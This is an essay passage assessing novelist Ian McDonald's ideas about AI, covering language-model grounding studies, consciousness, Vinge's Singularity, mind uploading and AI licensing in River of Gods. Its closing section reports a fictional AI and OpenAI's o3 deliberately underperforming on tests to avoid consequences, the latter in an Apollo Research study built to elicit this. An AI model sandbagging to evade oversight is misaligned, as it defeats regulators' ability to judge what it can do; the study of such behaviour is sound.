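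The Trimurti is the weakest part of McDonald's comparison. It appears in later Hindu texts, but most traditions of worship don't put three gods jointly at the top. Vaishnavas regard Vishnu as supreme, Shaivas regard Shiva as supreme, and Shaktas the Goddess. McDonald's large AI is made up of small ones, and many Hindu philosophers would object that the one comes first and appears as many gods. He did say that the pantheon "cascades down as well", which partly answers this objection. He also knew the idea of a single reality behind the many gods, because, as Shenoy notes, he called Part Two of *River of Gods* "Sat Chid Ekam Brahma", which means roughly "being, consciousness, the one Brahman".

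McDonald said that the resemblance "rather pleased me aesthetically", and he never claimed that it proved anything. Its appeal is a good reason to put it in a novel but isn't evidence about how AI would work. He seems to like this pattern wherever he finds it. Later in the same answer he described an exhibition of Jewish micrography, in which small letters form a big letter and still smaller ones form the small letters, and said it had shown him how to think about nanotechnology for his Turkish novel. The parable of the elephant, which he gave SFFWorld as a model for his plot, has a similar structure. Because the pattern suits gods, calligraphy, nanotechnology and a conspiracy thriller equally well, we can't learn much from it about AI in particular.

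### Language models as a test

When McDonald gave this answer, nobody could hold a long conversation with a computer. People now do so with language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of mostly human-written text. That training weakens his claim that software develops under conditions unlike ours. As he said, a language model has no body and its owner can copy it at will, but it learns from a record of people responding to their own surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues call such systems "anthropomimetic", meaning that their makers build and train them to reproduce the visible products of human thought.

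McDonald could reply that language models are copies of an intelligence, and the label fits them better than it fitted anything in 2012. But if every human-like AI is a copy and every strange one is an intelligence in its own right, no AI could ever be evidence against his view. It's more useful to check how closely the processes behind the models' conversation resemble human thought.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", a task psychologists had already given to people. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and word association. They checked whether models and people used each kind for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, where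 1 would be a perfect match. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and bigger models did no better.

The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. The 0.97 compares the averages of two groups of people, and averaging smooths out individual quirks, so a single person would match the group less well. But this wouldn't explain why models from rival companies all differ from people in the same direction.

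The models did far better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly a word relates to, say, emotion or touch. The best then reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and bigger models did better on this task. The researchers also looked inside two small Gemma models from Google and found internal features that correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 for most of the qualities tested. So the models contain information about human experience, but when they answer freely they don't draw on it as people do. This supports McDonald more than a casual chat with one of the models would.

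His claim about bodies also has some support. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of words with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models matched the human ratings well for emotion but much less well for the senses and movement, as his argument predicts for something that has only read about bodies. GPT-4 had also learned from images, and the study suggests that this brought its ratings closer to people's.

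The best evidence on the other side comes from brain recordings. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) played a 30-minute podcast to nine epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. They gave the same words to GPT-2 XL, an older language model that processes each word through 48 layers in turn. In a region that includes Broca's area, which is important for language, the model's early layers best predicted brain activity soon after a word began, and deeper layers best predicted later activity. The correlation between depth and timing was 0.85. The brain and the model seem to process a word in a similar order.

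Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, are more doubtful. They used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted the brain activity in all three languages, but the choice of layer made little difference, and the models did not consistently beat a much simpler method that gives each word the same meaning in every sentence. Yang and colleagues conclude that brains and models may both reflect what words mean without doing the same computations. Their scanner took one picture every two seconds, which is too slow to catch the split-second order that Goldstein and colleagues measured, so both results can be right. Neither study tested a recent frontier model.

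Overall, the evidence doesn't fit the homunculus view. Today's models learn a great deal about people and can report it when asked, but they organise at least some of it in a way that they share with each other and not with us. McDonald's two categories don't quite cover this. A language model gets its material by copying, but some of its habits seem to come from its own circumstances, such as having learned everything from text.

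None of this settles whether such a model is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues try to quantify the disagreement. They sort theories of consciousness by what consciousness is supposed to depend on: outward behaviour, computation, physical cause-and-effect structure, the workings of a living organism, or an organism's interaction with its environment. They combine a person's confidence in each kind of theory with the evidence about a particular system. A human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00. Current language models score anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and the researchers warn against treating this as a measured range. In a related project, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively.

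McDonald's two ideas are in tension here. His argument about environment suggests that bodies and surroundings make minds what they are, which makes it natural to favour theories that tie consciousness to a living organism. On those theories, a program in a data centre is unlikely to be conscious. But his pantheon of small AIs is possible only if computation is enough to produce a mind. He could hold both views by saying that environment determines what a mind is like and computation determines whether there is one, but he has never said so in an interview.

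## The Singularity, leaving the body and limits on AI

If computation is enough to produce a mind, a person might one day be able to move into a computer. McDonald mocked that hope in 2001. The hope is separate from the Singularity, though the same enthusiasts often believe in both, so his mockery isn't necessarily a verdict on the Singularity as well.

The best-known account of the Singularity is by the American computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than ours. Those minds would take over invention, including the design of still better minds, and each round would be faster than the last. People could no more foresee the result than animals could have foreseen us. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and without it he expected only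 a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge listed four ways the Singularity might happen. Computers could become awake and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network could wake up together with its users. People could also become superhuman through very close links with computers or improvements to the brain. He didn't include uploading. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he mentioned mind uploads as one of the human-centred possibilities that enthusiasts liked to concentrate on, and said these were only part of a much broader range.

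So an AI could design its own successors until no human understood them, while everybody kept their bodies. Or a tax clerk's mind could be moved into a computer without becoming any more intelligent. The computer might run that mind a thousand times faster. Vinge would have called this "weak superhumanity", but he doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years.

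### A slow waking

McDonald doesn't use the word "Singularity" in the interviews with Gevers, SFFWorld, Lightspeed or de la Guardia. All of them predate ChatGPT, so he wasn't talking about generative AI either. He came closest to the subject in an essay for the BBC, quoted in Futurismic's *Ian McDonald on our digital doppelgangers* (2009). He suggested that the information people put online is growing into a second self, a "You2", which will resemble its owner more and more closely, make decisions without asking, and talk to other people's You2s.

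McDonald wrote, "Perhaps there will never be a single moment when computers become aware." He thought they might wake slowly, as a baby makes objects and words out of patches of colour and patterns of sound, and he saw no reason they should grow up faster than we do.

The blogger at Futurismic thought McDonald was almost conceding that a "soft takeoff" Singularity had already begun. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, used that term for a transition that takes years, rather than a hard takeoff that might be over in less than a hundred hours. The waking McDonald described is certainly slow enough. But he was describing machines that become aware, and Vinge's Singularity requires machines that become cleverer than us. A You2 that grows up at a child's pace into something like its owner wouldn't meet that requirement. A whole society of You2s might, since it would resemble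 Vinge's waking network, but McDonald compared them with children.

### The attack on Minsky

When Gevers asked about *Hearts, Hands and Voices* (1992), a novel full of living technology, McDonald responded by criticizing Marvin Minsky. He said Minsky wanted us all to fling off our "shoddy little meat carapaces" and take on "superior bodies of metal and silicon". The description is rude but close to Minsky's view. In a 1994 essay for *Scientific American*, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", Minsky proposed that people replace the failing parts of their bodies, and eventually their brains, with artificial ones. He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children.

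McDonald called this "dead wrong" and "deeply dull", and made several arguments in a few sentences. He started from the claim that the split between the biological and the mechanical is artificial. This is an odd premise for him because it supports Minsky. If nothing fundamental separates living things from machines, it's hard to see why a mind would have to stay in a living thing. Vinge used a similar premise for the opposite purpose when he told Richard Marshall in a *3:AM Magazine* interview that intelligence can probably run on a variety of materials, some of them much faster than ours.

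McDonald next argued that machines must become more like biological systems because evolution works in any environment. Evolution needs things that copy themselves imperfectly and whose differences affect how many copies survive, and software can meet those conditions. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer, called Tierra, with small self-copying programs and allowed copying errors. Shorter, parasitic programs soon evolved that reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions. So McDonald was right that evolution doesn't need biological bodies, but "must" is too strong, because most software doesn't evolve this way. A bank can run exact copies of a program on ten thousand machines for years, and engineers usually make any changes.

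The argument works better as a warning to people who hope to upload. Uploaded minds that copied themselves freely would tend to crowd out those that didn't, so someone who left the body to escape nature might still face natural selection inside the machine. In 2010 Vinge asked what the "unit of natural selection" would be in the new era, and he thought the answer might matter more than anything else for long-term optimism. He also thought machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with biological life, a milder version of McDonald's claim. Neither point shows that uploading is impossible.

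In 2001, McDonald predicted that machines would become more biological. That is compatible with his 2012 claim that AI won't think like us, but it undermines his reasons for that claim, which were that software has no body and can copy itself endlessly. If machines literally came to grow, wear out and compete for food or its equivalent, some of those differences would disappear, and the machines' concerns might move closer to ours.

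The You2s of 2009 are a harder case for him because they have no bodies either, yet he expected them to resemble us more and more. He might have answered that they were made from our own records. In the podcast he described a disembodied brain in a box as a copy of an intelligence, and in the earlier BBC essay he called the finished You2 "a copy of a personality in a box".

### An old religious wish

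McDonald also accused Minsky of "Platonic dualism", the belief that the soul is separate from the body and better off without it. He said this belief had long been common in science fiction, in the dream of a bodiless superintelligence taking infinite pleasure in "Knowing Big Stuff About the All". According to McDonald, Julian of Norwich was doing the same thing in her convent cell in the twelfth century.

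Julian is a poor example. She lived in the fourteenth century, in a cell attached to a church, and her visions are full of Christ's bleeding body. In one passage she finds God's care even in the emptying of the bowels.

The charge doesn't quite fit Minsky either. By McDonald's own account, Minsky wanted metal bodies, which are still bodies. Minsky also thought that minds are what brains do, so he had no need for a soul that could exist without matter. There is still some resemblance to Plato, because anyone who hopes to upload their mind must think that what matters about a person is a pattern, and that the flesh carrying it is replaceable.

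Others have made the religious comparison since. Tiso (2018), in *On remembering to back-up grandpa*, calls uploading a new faith in a new kind of afterlife, which borrows the language of computing as older faiths borrowed from the science of their day. That may be true of many believers, but an ancient wish can still come true, as the wish to fly did. Vinge, whom journalists often asked about a "Rapture of the Nerds", replied in 2010 that there were "religious analogies in all directions". One of his scenarios, in which every object is filled with networked sensors and processors, reminded him more of animism than of the apocalypse. McDonald can hardly treat a resemblance to religion as a refutation, since he later modelled an AI on the Hindu pantheon and was pleased with the fit.

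### Gödel and the PlayStation

"Godel's going to shaft you in the end," McDonald added, without explaining how. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable, provided a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. McDonald had just told Minsky to keep his "higher mathematical truths", so he probably meant that a mind hoping to know everything will be disappointed. That's fair, but a human mathematician working from axioms faces the same limit, and a machine could be far more intelligent than us without knowing everything.

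The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made a stronger argument from Gödel, which McDonald didn't make. They argued that for any machine following fixed rules, a human can see the truth of a statement that the machine can't prove, so the human mind isn't such a machine. If they're right, ordinary computers can't run a human mind, and Vinge conceded that we might never see a Singularity if Penrose's critique was valid. The usual reply is that the statement is guaranteed to be true only if the machine's rules are consistent. Nobody could check that for rules as complicated as those a brain might follow, so the human has no advantage.

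The rest of McDonald's attack is a matter of taste. He thought a life of pure thought would be boring and said he would "hold on to the Playstation". Many people would agree, but an upload needn't live like that. Cold Takes, a blog by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, describes a digital copy that sends signals to a virtual body in a virtual world. Its example is the American football player Jerry Rice, whose simulated version gives interviews, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes. A copy like this could play video games too.

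This is the best reply to McDonald's complaint about losing the body, because it gives the uploaded mind surroundings to respond to. It doesn't settle whether the simulated Rice would feel anything, or whether he would be Rice.

### Whether the copy would be you

McDonald raised the question of identity himself in the BBC essay. He allowed that a You2 might be you in every detail and "technically immortal", as long as somebody kept the hardware running and updated, but objected that "the original you still goes down that dark valley". This is a better objection than any he made against Minsky, because it applies even if the technology works.

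Suppose a hospital scans an eighty-year-old woman on Monday, she phones her copy on Tuesday to compare memories, and she dies on Friday. If the copy were her, she should be able to face Friday calmly, but most people in her position couldn't. According to NeuroLogica Blog's *Digital Immortality* (2007), writers about uploading never fully answer the question of whether the copy is the same person. Parfit would say that she should care less about this than she does, because her memories and character will continue.

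Surgeons could instead replace her neurons one at a time with artificial ones that do the same job, while she stays awake and talking. There would never be two of her, and no original would be left behind to die. Minsky's proposal to replace the body bit by bit is closer to this than to copying. But if the surgeons kept the old neurons and put them back together, a second woman would wake up with a good claim to be the original, so gradual replacement may only make the problem harder to notice.

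McDonald is more generous to copies in his fiction than in his essay. In *Necroville*, tiny machines rebuild the dead, and in "The Days of Solomon Gursky" he took the idea much further. He told Gevers that in such a society being Dead would eventually become normal, and "meat life" would seem as restricted as life in the womb. By the end of the story, people have abolished "life" altogether and, he said, reached the "meat/machine fusion" he had been talking about.

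This fits his attack on Minsky, because although his future humans have left ordinary flesh behind, they haven't become pure thought. They are made of machines that behave almost like living cells, and they can reshape the physical world. It's harder to square with the 2009 BBC essay. By that essay's reasoning, a person whom machines rebuild after death is also a copy, and the original stays dead. But McDonald wrote this story eleven years before the essay, and a novelist can suppose for the length of a story that resurrection works.

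### A private universe

In the 2012 podcast the hosts brought up a different route to living forever. Hugh Everett, the physicist after whom McDonald named the hero of *Planesrunner*, proposed that when a quantum event has several possible outcomes, they all happen, each in its own branch of reality. The hosts had read that Everett thought this made everyone immortal. McDonald had used the argument in a story, "A Ghost Samba", about a man searching for a dead musician's unfinished album.

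He explained it with a gun that fires or doesn't, depending on a quantum event. You die in one branch and survive in the other, but you can't experience being dead, so you always find yourself in the one where you survived. If every threat to your life works like this, you'll keep surviving until somebody invents immortality.

McDonald told Lightspeed that the idea was appealing but "banishes everyone", because each person would end up in a private universe that suited them perfectly, where other people were only "quantum echoes". This goes further than the theory, which implies that you survive but not that you get what you want. In many of the branches where you survive a shooting, you're badly hurt. On Everett's theory, other people are also as real as you are, and from their point of view you're the one who dies. You could expect to outlive everybody you know, which is lonely but isn't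 the solipsism McDonald complained about.

The argument itself also has a problem. Nobody experiences being dead, but it doesn't follow that everyone must go on having experiences, and most deaths are slow declines that don't depend on a single quantum event.

In both 2001 and 2012, McDonald used masturbation as his insult for these hopes, which reflects his objection to minds that need nobody else. He told Gevers that what he could salvage from the ending of *Hearts, Hands and Voices* was that "communication is all we have". On that view, a digital world full of people who talk and argue should bother him less than a solitary mind contemplating mathematics.

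McDonald had also told Gevers about an old literary convention that, because we can't have immortality, it has to have such terrible drawbacks that nobody would want it. "Ask Count Dracula," he said. This is a reason to be suspicious of his own complaints, made at various times, that living forever would be boring, wouldn't save the original person and would be lonely. He may be right each time, but a storyteller would be drawn to all three complaints whether or not they were true.

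### Licences

McDonald has said much less about limits on AI. When SFFWorld asked for a taste of *River of Gods*, he gave a list that included a Krishna Cop whose job is to "track down and excommunicate unlicensed 'aeais'". He didn't say whether the licences were a good idea or recommend any real-world policy.

Readers can take the novel's ban in several ways:

- **As a warning.** The aeais hide their abilities and conspire where no one person can see the whole plan, which is a fair reason to want police.
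- **As satire.** A government department "excommunicates" software under an American law, and some of the suspects work in a soap opera.
- **As sympathy for the hunted.** McAuley reads the hidden plot as a struggle for freedom, and SF Encyclopedia notes that in "The Little Goddess" the heroine becomes a benevolent goddess with an AI's help.

His other remarks suggest some sympathy for the aeais. He told Gevers that he naturally identifies with "the marginalised", and he called Mr Nandha an "assassin", an unusual word for somebody who deletes programs. He also explained that the restrictions on the resurrected dead in *Necroville* protect the "vested interests of the living". The Dead never fall ill and live forever, so their investments could wreck the economy. If he thought of the aeais in the same way, he would see the ban mainly as people guarding their own position. But he was talking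 about a different book, and "assassin" is also a good word for a thriller. Without a statement from him about the ban, none of the three readings can count as his opinion.

The ban may also have helped him in a practical way as a writer. Vinge said in 1993 that science fiction writers increasingly felt an "opaque wall" across the future, because they couldn't describe a world run by minds beyond their own. He told Marshall that they get round it with devices such as a disaster that slows progress. A law against the cleverest machines has a similar effect. *River of Gods* is set seventeen years after the latest date Vinge thought likely, and its characters still worry about cricket and their marriages.

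Vinge didn't think such a law could work in reality. Advances in automation give such large economic and military advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The novel's Bharat, which takes in programmers and aeais that stricter countries drive out, could illustrate this. But Vinge's argument is weaker where governments agree on the rules and building the technology takes equipment that is hard to hide. It gives reason to expect that some developers will evade a ban, but the ban can still delay the technology.

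### Passing and failing the Turing test

In the novel, the soap star's line about failing a Turing test on purpose points to another weakness in the ban, though a machine clever enough to pass wouldn't necessarily be able to fail deliberately. To do that, it would have to realise that it was taking a test, know what would happen if it passed, and care about the result. A program could imitate people very well without doing any of these things.

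In the novel, though, the law gives a machine that wants to survive a reason to act stupid. Any regulator who punishes high scores has the same problem, because a low score could mean that the machine is weak or that it's hiding its ability.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experiment close to this situation. The researchers let OpenAI's o3 model find documents warning of consequences for models that did too well on a chemistry test, and the model sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers. They had designed the situation to encourage this, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use. They could also read the model's plan to fail in its written reasoning. The aeai in the novel hides its deception more carefully, although it does tell a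 journalist about it.
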